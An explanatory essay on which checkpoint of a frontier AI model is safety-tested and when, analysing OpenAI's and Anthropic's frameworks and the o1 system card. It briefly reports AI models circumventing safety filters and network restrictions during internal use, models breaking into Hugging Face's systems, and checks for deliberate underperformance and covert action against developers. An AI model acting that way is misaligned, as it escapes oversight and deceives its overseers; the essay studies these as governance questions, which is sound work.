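# Which version of a frontier AI model is safety-tested, and when

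## How a model is built, tested and released

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities, mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Many have also published policies on what they will do if a test finds such an ability. But a model changes throughout its months of development. Its developer saves many versions, gives some to testers, lets its own staff work with others, and releases one or two. So when a company says it tested its model, readers can't tell from that alone which version the testers had, or who was already using the model by then.

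### From training run to public release

Development begins with pre-training. The developer starts with a neural network whose parameters (the numbers that determine its output) are random, then gradually adjusts them until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. For Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, that collection included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

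At this stage the network has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant, and post-training makes it a usable one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some developers add an earlier step. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company did "mid-training" to improve specific knowledge and capabilities before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training can add abilities, such as reasoning at length or using tools, and the developer also uses it to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The model's abilities and refusals can both still change late in development.

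The developer periodically saves a copy of all the model's parameters, called a checkpoint or, at Anthropic, a "snapshot". Each checkpoint is a complete working model, and anyone who has the file can run it, copy it or train it further. When the developer thinks a checkpoint is good enough to release, it becomes the release candidate, but it may still fail. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

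Developers often let their own employees use a model for practical work, such as programming, before customers have access. This is called internal deployment. Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Opus 5 before the model was public and published the findings with the release. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to reach a service illegitimately.

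Public release can come in steps too. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the system card for both, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and goes only to a small number of trusted partners.

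Customers also get more than a checkpoint. The developer can start each conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. It can also run filters, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. The developer can change the system prompt or the filters without training the model further.

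### Six months in the life of an invented model

The dates below are for a hypothetical model. They show when a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do in a dangerous field, might take place.

| Date | What the developer does | What a test begun now would examine | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Starts pre-training | Nothing useful yet | Everything |
| 13 March | Ends pre-training and saves checkpoint A | Raw knowledge | Reasoning, tool use, refusals |
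| 13 April | Gives checkpoint B to its own programmers | A half-trained assistant | Two months of post-training |
| 18 May | Saves checkpoint C, a near-final checkpoint | Most of what the finished model can do, if little changes | 25 days of post-training, system prompt, filters |
| 12 June | Stops training; checkpoint D is the release candidate | The parameters that customers will get | System prompt, filters, tools |
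| 23 June | Opens the model to a few organisations | The product in use | Safeguards, in response to early problems |
| 30 June | Opens the model to everyone | The product in use | Later updates, new tools, cleverer prompting by users |

Time is the obstacle to testing checkpoint D, which otherwise looks like the obvious choice. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that an automated comparison with earlier models takes days. A "bottleneck assessment" checks whether a model has a particular skill that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold of concern, and longer if the results are worrying. Full simulations of an attack, in which novices attempt the steps with and without the model's help,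 cost so much that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

A two-week test of D that starts on 12 June ends on 26 June, three days after the first customers get access. The developer can postpone the release, shorten the test, or do the long tests on C in May and give D a lighter check. The last option makes near-final checkpoints important to this subject, and it led to the dispute over OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024. The Forum reports that some developers are exploring a version of this option that uses automated measures to confirm that later changes stay within bounds, but that these techniques "are not yet reliable".

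### The versions a tester may receive

Testing an early checkpoint gives the most warning, but the results are the least certain guide to the final model. The Forum cautions that benchmarks may reveal little before fine-tuning, and that it is hard to predict final ability from early snapshots. xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 to test its refusal policy. The results xAI reported were for the final deployed checkpoint unless it stated otherwise. Refusals are largely a product of post-training, so xAI may have changed the model's refusal behaviour after the outside tests. Outside testers sometimes get more than one version. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had two pre-release checkpoints of one model and ran its question-and-answer tests on the more recent one.

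A near-final checkpoint is closer to the released model than earlier checkpoints are, but it is not identical to it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". The term does not specify how near, and could describe a checkpoint from a day or a month before the end of training.

Testers may also receive a variant that the developer has trained not to refuse, or has not given safety training. Anthropic calls this a "helpful-only" version and the Forum calls it a "low-refusal" model. It exists because refusals hide what a model can do. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus to an ordinary model, which refuses 90 and answers the other ten correctly. The tester can't tell whether the model could have answered the 90 it refused. This matters because an attacker may get those answers by finding a jailbreak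 (a prompt that defeats the refusal training) or by stealing the parameters and training the refusals away. The non-refusing variant answers all 100 questions, so the tester can see how many it gets right.

Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Testers also write better prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, and sometimes train the model further on the task being tested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes several companies on elicitation. Anthropic's policy at the time called for testing models without safety training, on the assumption that jailbreaks and theft were possible. OpenAI called for testing a version with a negligible rate of refusals, and regarded any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This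 caution is sensible because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release.

A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections work, so it needs the released version, with its system prompt and filters switched on. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, makes deployment depend on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in biology and chemistry. A helpful-only variant would fail this test by design, and its failure would not show what customers can extract from the released version.

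Anthropic tested two versions of Opus 5 on covert influence campaigns. The helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused the task. From the refusals alone, Anthropic could not have told whether the model was incapable or merely unwilling. It also matters whether a test includes the filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor model, reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as an agent. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the result reflects the model's training and doesn't measure how often the complete product would have stopped the same requests.

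A variant's age also doesn't determine whether it refuses requests. Our invented developer could make a helpful-only variant from checkpoint A, C or D, and the variant would have the same date as the checkpoint it came from. Companies often use several versions in one investigation. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of its check for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. The company sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot.

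### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models and what it does when they become dangerous. The first appeared in September 2023, and in December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had one. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine addressed when or how often to test, and only seven addressed elicitation.

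A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic uses real-time filters, limits on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the parameters. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached the threshold, and it treats Opus 5 as having done so. A company that applies safeguards in advance like this depends less on the exact test result, but it still has to judge when a new model needs stronger ones.

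A system card is the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Anthropic also issues periodic "risk reports" that cover all its models together. Developers can revise a card after publishing it, and the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two sets of small corrections from February 2026. More importantly, a card published on release day gives the public no warning of risks during the months before release. It can only describe those risks in retrospect, as OpenAI now does in a separate chapter on internal deployment in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

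A threshold commits a company to adding certain safeguards before a given kind of exposure, such as public release, if the model has a certain capability. Until someone tests for that capability, the company does not know whether it must add them. If the exposure begins before the test result arrives, the model may have spent weeks above the threshold with safeguards meant for a weaker model. A late test can still limit further harm, but it cannot prevent harm done during those weeks.

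So the deadline for a test depends on the danger. The Forum observes that misuse by people with few resources typically requires wide deployment, so for that risk a test shortly before public release can be early enough. It says other harms could come sooner: a model that acts autonomously might take unexpected actions even in a controlled setting, a deceptive model might undermine the tests, and a capable attacker might steal the parameters during training. OpenAI's framework similarly calls for safeguards against misuse before deployment and security controls during development at its "High" level. At its "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release the model. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the model lists stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among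 the steps the company took to secure its internal work.

On the invented calendar, a test that begins on 18 May comes five weeks after staff first use the model and five weeks before customers do.

### Version, timing and internal use

Disagreements about testing often confuse three separate questions: which version the testers examine, how carefully they examine it, and when. A company could test checkpoint D with great care in June, and have exactly the right parameters, but only after its programmers had worked with checkpoint B for two months.

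Companies can also choose when to test and whether to do so once or repeatedly. A company could test A in March, before anyone used the model for work, and learn little about the assistant that post-training would produce. It could also test at every stage. Anthropic says it generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its judgment on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Some frameworks base the timing of new tests on how much time has passed or how much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) has grown.

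The remaining question is whether internal use requires a test at all. A company could answer the other two questions in the strictest way, by fully testing the exact released version before any customer has access, and still not have to assess the model on 13 April if its framework counts only external release as a trigger. Senate Bill 53 mentions extensive internal use alongside deployment. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous...*. Neither the bill nor the statement establishes whether a company should have to test a model when staff first use it for work, or how thorough that test would have to be.

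## What company frameworks say about the version to be tested

OpenAI promises to test every new frontier model before deploying it, but its testing rules do not require it to test the checkpoint it releases. The company had two frameworks in force in late 2026. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in version 2, is its own policy on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and explains how the company meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the older wording still matters most.

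We can't infer from OpenAI's wording what Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon promise. Anthropic has organised its policy around a different kind of document, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's clause by clause.

### OpenAI's rules on testing before release

The Preparedness Framework covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its firmest promise on testing, in section 3.3, is that "every covered model undergoes" a suite of automated tests before deployment. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI submits the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. It then makes recommendations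 to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them.

Only the automated tests are required for every covered model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that automated comparisons take days, so on the invented calendar, the developer could stop training on 12 June, run an automated suite on checkpoint D, and still open the model to its first customers on 23 June. A deep dive would be much harder to fit between those dates.

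Section 3.1 of OpenAI's framework comes closest to naming the version to be tested. The tests "are intended to approximate" everything an attacker could extract from the "deployment candidate model", which is OpenAI's term for a release candidate. For these tests, OpenAI uses the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), and a variant that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the parameters, it may also fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

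So the section states an aim and lets testers pursue it with parameters that customers will never receive. Testers must infer some things about one model from another, since the non-refusing variant may be a separate model. They have to infer less about checkpoint D if they test a non-refusing variant of D than if they test a variant of checkpoint C, which came 25 days of training earlier. "Approximate" could cover both variants, and OpenAI sets no limit on how much training may separate the tested model from the candidate.

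### Choosing a checkpoint during development

Under Section 3.2, OpenAI's framework covers new or updated deployments. Examples include every frontier model the company plans to release externally, some agents that only its staff use, and existing models whose conditions of use have changed significantly. If OpenAI's "forecasts and threat models" justify treating a model still in development as a possible severe risk before external release, the company says it "will select an appropriate checkpoint during development" and apply the framework to it.

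Despite the word "will", this sentence requires OpenAI to test a development checkpoint only if its own forecasters expect a severe risk before release. In that case, OpenAI chooses the checkpoint, and testing one is enough. Either an early or a late checkpoint could count as "appropriate".

Forecasts are a reasonable basis for deciding when to begin testing. Nobody can run every expensive test on every saved copy of a model, and the results for earlier models give some idea of what the next one will do. But forecasts are least reliable when a model improves unexpectedly, which is when an early test would be most useful.

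The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that wants to release the model. But Section 3.2 has no guidance for the group on choosing between checkpoints, and it does not give outsiders a say. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can ask for a summary of the test results, with some limits for sensitive information.

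### Footnote 6

Many models are modified copies of earlier ones. A developer can fine-tune a model with further training, distil it by training another model to imitate it, or quantize it by storing its parameters less precisely so that it costs less to run. Under footnote 6, if OpenAI has already determined that the original model is below the High threshold, such a copy "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

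OpenAI had a practical reason not to count every compressed copy of a model as a new model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up. If every compressed copy counted, testers would spend much of their time on models slightly worse than ones they had already tested.

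The presumption is easier to defend for compression than for fine-tuning, because quantizing a model rarely makes it better at anything, while fine-tuning can add skills. The footnote also sets no limit on how much training counts as fine-tuning. A month of reinforcement learning on difficult programming tasks might qualify, though it could affect a model's hacking ability far more than quantization would.

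The exception also has a problem. The footnote belongs to an entry in section 3.2 that covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and somebody has to measure such an increase to discover it. Even without a new round of dangerous-capability tests, OpenAI would have some evidence, such as scores on ordinary programming and science benchmarks and the experience of its own staff. This evidence would probably reveal a broad improvement, but a narrow one, for example in troubleshooting a particular laboratory procedure, would be easier to miss.

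OpenAI can no longer rely on the footnote for its strongest models in every field. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI can't cite a below-High rating to presume that a fine-tuned Astra is harmless there. However, section 3.2 also limits the framework to deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report (OpenAI's record of its protections and how well they work). An update to a model already at High may therefore need no new assessment, unless someone thinks it could plausibly reach Critical or cross a threshold in another field.

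Such an update already has the protections designed for High, so a missed test does less damage than it would for a model with no protections. The remaining danger is that the model reaches the next level unnoticed. Successive models in a product line do sometimes move up a level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, though in that case OpenAI did reassess. The footnote is also unclear about a model that is above High in one field and below it in another, as a strong hacking model with modest biology skills might be.

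### How a release can differ from the tested version

Suppose the invented developer adopts OpenAI's framework. On 18 May it makes a non-refusing variant of checkpoint C and runs the automated biology tests. The variant scores 52%, below the 60% that would indicate a possible High capability. On 1 June the developer's safety group concludes that the model is below High.

Training continues until 12 June. A non-refusing variant of checkpoint D would score 63%, but nobody makes one because the general benchmarks have barely moved and no one expects a jump. On 23 June, the first customers receive checkpoint D without the safeguards that a High model needs.

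Whether the developer has broken the rules depends on what "model" means in "every covered model". If it means the product that the company is developing, then C and D are two stages of one model, and that model was tested. If it means an exact set of parameters, D is a new model. But D is also a fine-tuned copy of a model that the group had found to be below High, and under footnote 6 such copies are presumed to need nothing more.

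There are good arguments that testing D would better serve the framework's purpose. Section 3.2 covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, which certainly includes D, and makes no exception for models with a tested ancestor. Section 3.1 names the deployment candidate, and checkpoint C was not the candidate on 18 May. The footnote refers to "safety measures", which could mean safeguards and not tests. These arguments don't establish a breach, because the footnote appears under the heading "Testing scope" and its natural subject is whether an update needs to go through the process again.

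Small updates after release create a similar difficulty, because the footnote doesn't make clear which earlier version each update should be compared with. Suppose a product starts at 52% and three updates each add three points, bringing it to 61%. OpenAI will notice the nine-point gain if it compares each update with the last version it tested, but it will see only three small changes if each untested update inherits the original finding.

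The public would not necessarily learn which version OpenAI tested. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each field, its reasons for deploying, and any other decisive context. It does not specifically promise to identify the tested checkpoint or to report how much training followed. OpenAI published this wording four months after releasing o1, whose system card had led to a dispute over which version it had tested.

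### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. However, it is no stricter about which version must be tested. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which permits tests at any stage without requiring one at a particular stage. Models within the framework's scope do undergo automated tests before deployment, but OpenAI does not specify a checkpoint.

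The framework is more demanding about changes after an assessment, at least for models subject to the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks, it will carry out a new assessment and update its report "as appropriate". One of its examples is a material change in capability through further post-training. OpenAI therefore recognises that later training can invalidate an earlier result, which usefully balances footnote 6.

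In the invented case, the rise from 52% to 63% could well qualify, but the developer would first need reason to believe it had occurred. A short test of checkpoint D would provide that reason, but the framework makes such tests optional. Under it, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, and the occasions "may include" the release of an updated model. OpenAI could therefore miss a required reassessment because it had not run the test likely to show that one was needed.

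For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exemption could apply often because OpenAI releases models frequently.

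OpenAI could also close the gap by using another provision, which requires it to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. It could write that its conclusion about checkpoint C expires after a certain amount of further training, or after a certain gain on a quick benchmark. The framework lets OpenAI decide whether to set such a limit.

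The table separates what OpenAI commits itself to from what it leaves to its own judgment.

| Clause | Binding words | Permissive or conditional words | Silent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, 3.1: target of the tests | None | Tests "are intended to approximate" what an attacker could get from the deployment candidate | How close the tested parameters must be to the candidate |
| Preparedness Framework, 3.2: models in development | OpenAI "will select" a checkpoint | Only if its own forecasts justify it; the checkpoint must be "appropriate" | Which checkpoint, and whether one is enough |
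| Preparedness Framework, footnote 6: modified copies | None | "Ordinarily" no additional measures if the original was below High | How to detect an increase; how to count several small ones |
| Preparedness Framework, 3.3: before deployment | "Every covered model" undergoes automated tests | Deep dives if the Safety Advisory Group wants them | Whether training may continue after the tests |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2.2: timing | None | Assessment "may take place" throughout the lifecycle | Which checkpoint |
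| Frontier Governance Framework, 2.3: before deployment | Models in scope "undergo" automated tests | None on the choice of version | Which checkpoint |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 4: later changes | OpenAI "will update" its report if its basis is materially undermined (EU only) | Updates "as appropriate"; lighter tests "may" follow a new release | How large a change is material |

### The promised rewrite

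OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) put it more strongly, reporting that OpenAI was "in the process of rewriting" it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

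OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its framework by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described new guidelines for training and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The ratings CNA reported in November also used version 2's levels.

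In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, and OpenAI set out stricter safeguards for it in blog posts. Those posts may describe better practice than the framework does, but a company can change a practice more quietly than a policy it has promised to follow.

Some of the new measures avoid the problem of choosing a version. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Monitoring a whole training run covers every version the run produces. It does not replace a capability evaluation, though. Monitoring can catch a model breaking into a server, but it won't reveal that a model could help make a pathogen if no one asks it to during the training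 run.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a more general process, in which a model moves through research, internal deployment and external deployment and needs a safety review to advance to each new stage. This is clearer than the checkpoint sentence in section 3.2, because every increase in access requires a review, whether or not severe risk is forecast. On the invented calendar, one review would take place before staff began using checkpoint B on 13 April and another before the first customers got access on 23 June.

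A developer with a rule about moving between stages still needs a rule about which version to test. If the June review relied on results from checkpoint C, the developer would face the same uncertainty about D as before. The Safety Advisory Group's role also looks looser in this description: OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas under section 3.3 the group receives a report on every covered model. The two descriptions are compatible if the November post refers to a wider set of decisions and the older requirement remains in force.

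### Anthropic's reports and other companies' practice

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a long chapter on the scope, timing, contents and external review of the company's periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and a section on the review before internal deployment.

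Periodic reporting can bring a model under scrutiny before its release. But each report has a cut-off date and training continues after it, so a sound conclusion about the models that existed in August may not hold for a checkpoint saved in September.

For individual releases, Anthropic's practice of judging the release candidate along with earlier snapshots is more specific than OpenAI's testing rules. In the invented case, this practice would reveal the jump to 63% if checkpoint D went through the biology tests. But Anthropic says only that it "generally" works this way, and a system card is better evidence of what a company did with one model than of what it must do with the next.

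Practice can also vary within a company. xAI's results for Grok 4 Fast came from a near-final checkpoint, but the company did not follow the same practice for Grok 4.20.

METR's count of companies whose frameworks address when or how often to test can include companies that don't specify which version to test. For example, a company that promises a test every six months has addressed frequency, but it could keep that promise by testing any checkpoint.

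### Who chooses what outside assessors see

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a deployment warrants independent testing and, if so, arranges it "when available and feasible". In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive internal resources, including model checkpoints, "based on what each evaluation needs".

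The terms are more restrictive for Apollo Research, which will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI promises it access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

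An assessor with an employee's access could look for checkpoint D and compare it with C, but an assessor who receives selected checkpoints can do so only if both are in the selection. Apollo has some protection against a poor selection, because its published reports will list questions that it couldn't assess, and OpenAI is not allowed to demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are not designed to check whether a released model has the same dangerous capabilities as the version that OpenAI tested.

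## The view that testing a near-final checkpoint is enough

An outside assessor who receives only checkpoint C can still reach a useful conclusion about D if the two are similar enough. OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it released o1 in December 2024. It had tested a near-final checkpoint for dangerous capabilities and decided that the results also held for the version customers got. Defenders of the practice accept that the two versions differ, but they think the difference is usually too small to change the conclusion. They also think that requiring tests of the exact released version would leave testers with less time and lead to worse results.

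### The o1 system card and its later addition

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. The original PDF of the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), dated 5 December, goes from the training data to the test results without listing the tested checkpoints. A careful reader could still learn that the tested and released models might differ, because OpenAI warned that figures for the model in use could vary slightly with "final parameters" and other factors, and described the model in its dangerous-capability tests as "near-final".

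The web version is more specific. In its "Scope of testing" section, OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. According to a note, OpenAI added this section on 19 December 2024, two weeks after the release, though the top of the page still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024". OpenAI kept editing the page after that. The web version's introduction mentions a safety-training method that the PDF's introduction doesn't, and its reference list gives 21 December as the access date for a paper on that method.

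According to the added section, OpenAI used the earlier, near-final checkpoint for external red teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for its Preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities. It used the released version mainly to test behaviour, with its own tests of refusals, jailbreaks, false statements and bias, along with multilingual tests and tests of the model's written reasoning.

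Not all of the testing described in the card used the near-final checkpoint. Red teamers used various snapshots between October and early December, METR tested "an earlier checkpoint", and a search for deception in the model's reasoning used answers from o1-preview. OpenAI also wrote that it tested throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The capability results in the card came from the near-final model, though a reader could easily take "final sweep" to mean a sweep of the final one.

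By the time OpenAI added the section, it had launched an improved o1, on 17 December. A note in the card excludes this model, but the main text is less clear, because it applies the earlier results to "the releases thereafter", in the plural. If we follow the note, then twelve days after the original release OpenAI was offering an o1 that the card did not cover.

### Why OpenAI thought the results still applied

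OpenAI said the changes after the near-final checkpoint included "better format following and instruction following". It called them incremental post-training improvements, said the base model was unchanged, and concluded that the earlier results still applied.

The base model is the network that comes out of pre-training. Keeping it fixed makes a large gain in general knowledge unlikely. But o1's ability to reason at length came from the reinforcement learning that followed pre-training, so two models with the same base can have very different abilities. OpenAI's argument therefore depends mostly on the changes being incremental. In the added section, OpenAI did not say when it saved the near-final checkpoint, how much training came afterwards, or how the two versions compared on any test.

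OpenAI's hacking results give some reason to think the late changes mattered. OpenAI tested o1 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into deliberately weak systems to find hidden text. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 13% of the college-level challenges and 13% of the professional-level ones. The older o1-preview had solved 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It then improved o1's instruction-following before release, so the released o1 may well have been better at hacking than the tested version.

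The rating could still be correct. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview Low for cybersecurity, so the released o1 could have matched o1-preview without needing a higher rating. To need one, it would have had to outperform o1-preview, perhaps by a lot, and improvements in formatting and following instructions seem unlikely to achieve that alone.

OpenAI had less room for error on biology. It rated o1 Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and its rules at the time prohibited releasing a model that still rated High after safety training. It chose Medium because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but non-experts would still lack the hands-on laboratory skills to create one. Better formatting doesn't give people those skills, so this conclusion probably still held after the last stretch of training.

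So in both fields the inference from the near-final checkpoint to the final model looks reasonable, but OpenAI did not explain why. Readers could not work it out for themselves until 19 December, because the original card did not say what had changed since the tests.

### What the US and UK institutes tested

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes both tested o1 before its release. OpenAI's card says only that they tested "a version of the o1 model". The institutes published a summary on 18 December, the day before OpenAI added its list of checkpoints. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, does not identify the checkpoint either, but it describes the faults of the version tested.

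The tested version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, then reported the results with these aids. They warned that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests, and said they made "no claims about the performance of other versions".

This warning covers almost the same issues as OpenAI's list of late improvements, but the institutes were more cautious. OpenAI treated formatting as a side issue that left earlier capability results valid, while the institutes limited their results to one version partly because of formatting problems. A model that can't format a command correctly will fail a hacking task even if it knows how to carry out the attack, so a small fix can raise its score a lot.

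The results themselves are mixed. The institutes compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test | o1 | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| US institute: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK institute: "apprentice"-level hacking challenges | 36% | 46% |
| UK institute: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK institute: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |
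| US institute: improving other AI models | 48% | 49% |

o1 matched the best other model on general reasoning but trailed by 17 points on software engineering. This is the pattern we would expect if clumsy tool use had held it back, though o1 may simply have been a weaker programmer. The American hacking result points the other way, as o1 solved everything the other models did plus three cryptography challenges. The institutes also cautioned that smaller differences could fall within the margin of error.

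The results partly support OpenAI's position. Apart from the cryptography challenges, o1 performed about as well as models that were already on the market, so a somewhat better version would not have added much to what attackers could already get. A developer can't make that argument for a new model that is well ahead of everything else.

### A margin for the remaining training

Capability evaluations are usually meant to determine whether a model is above or below a threshold. Engineers often answer such questions with a representative sample and a safety margin, and defenders of near-final testing can do the same.

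Suppose *s* is the score of the near-final checkpoint and *T* is the threshold. Let *g* be the gain from the remaining training, and *e* the extra ability that better prompts and tools would have revealed. The released model is below the threshold if

*s* + *e* + *g* < *T*

The inequality simplifies how real abilities combine, but it shows what each kind of rule can achieve. Testing the exact released version removes *g* but doesn't change *e*. If the rule also shortens the test, *e* may grow because testers have less time for elicitation.

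METR's experience with o1 suggests that *e* can be large. With METR's basic scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model on a set of long practical tasks. With a slightly adapted scaffold and no retraining, o1 did better than the best public model using the basic scaffold, and about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where o1 misused its tools. A developer could therefore learn more from a week of improving the scaffold for checkpoint C than from a quick test of checkpoint D.

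In the hypothetical biology tests, checkpoint C scored 52%, eight points below the threshold, and the remaining training added eleven points. If the developer had decided beforehand to test D unless C scored below 48%, C's score would have required a test of D, while a score of 35% would not have.

Under the rules in force for o1, OpenAI had an informal version of such a margin. The Safety Advisory Group looked more closely when a result met an indicator threshold or seemed to be approaching one. OpenAI also described all its results as a lower bound on the risk. But in the section added to the card, it did not estimate how much the last improvements could have added. Without an estimate of that gain, *g*, nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough, so evidence on how much models change late in training is central to this view.

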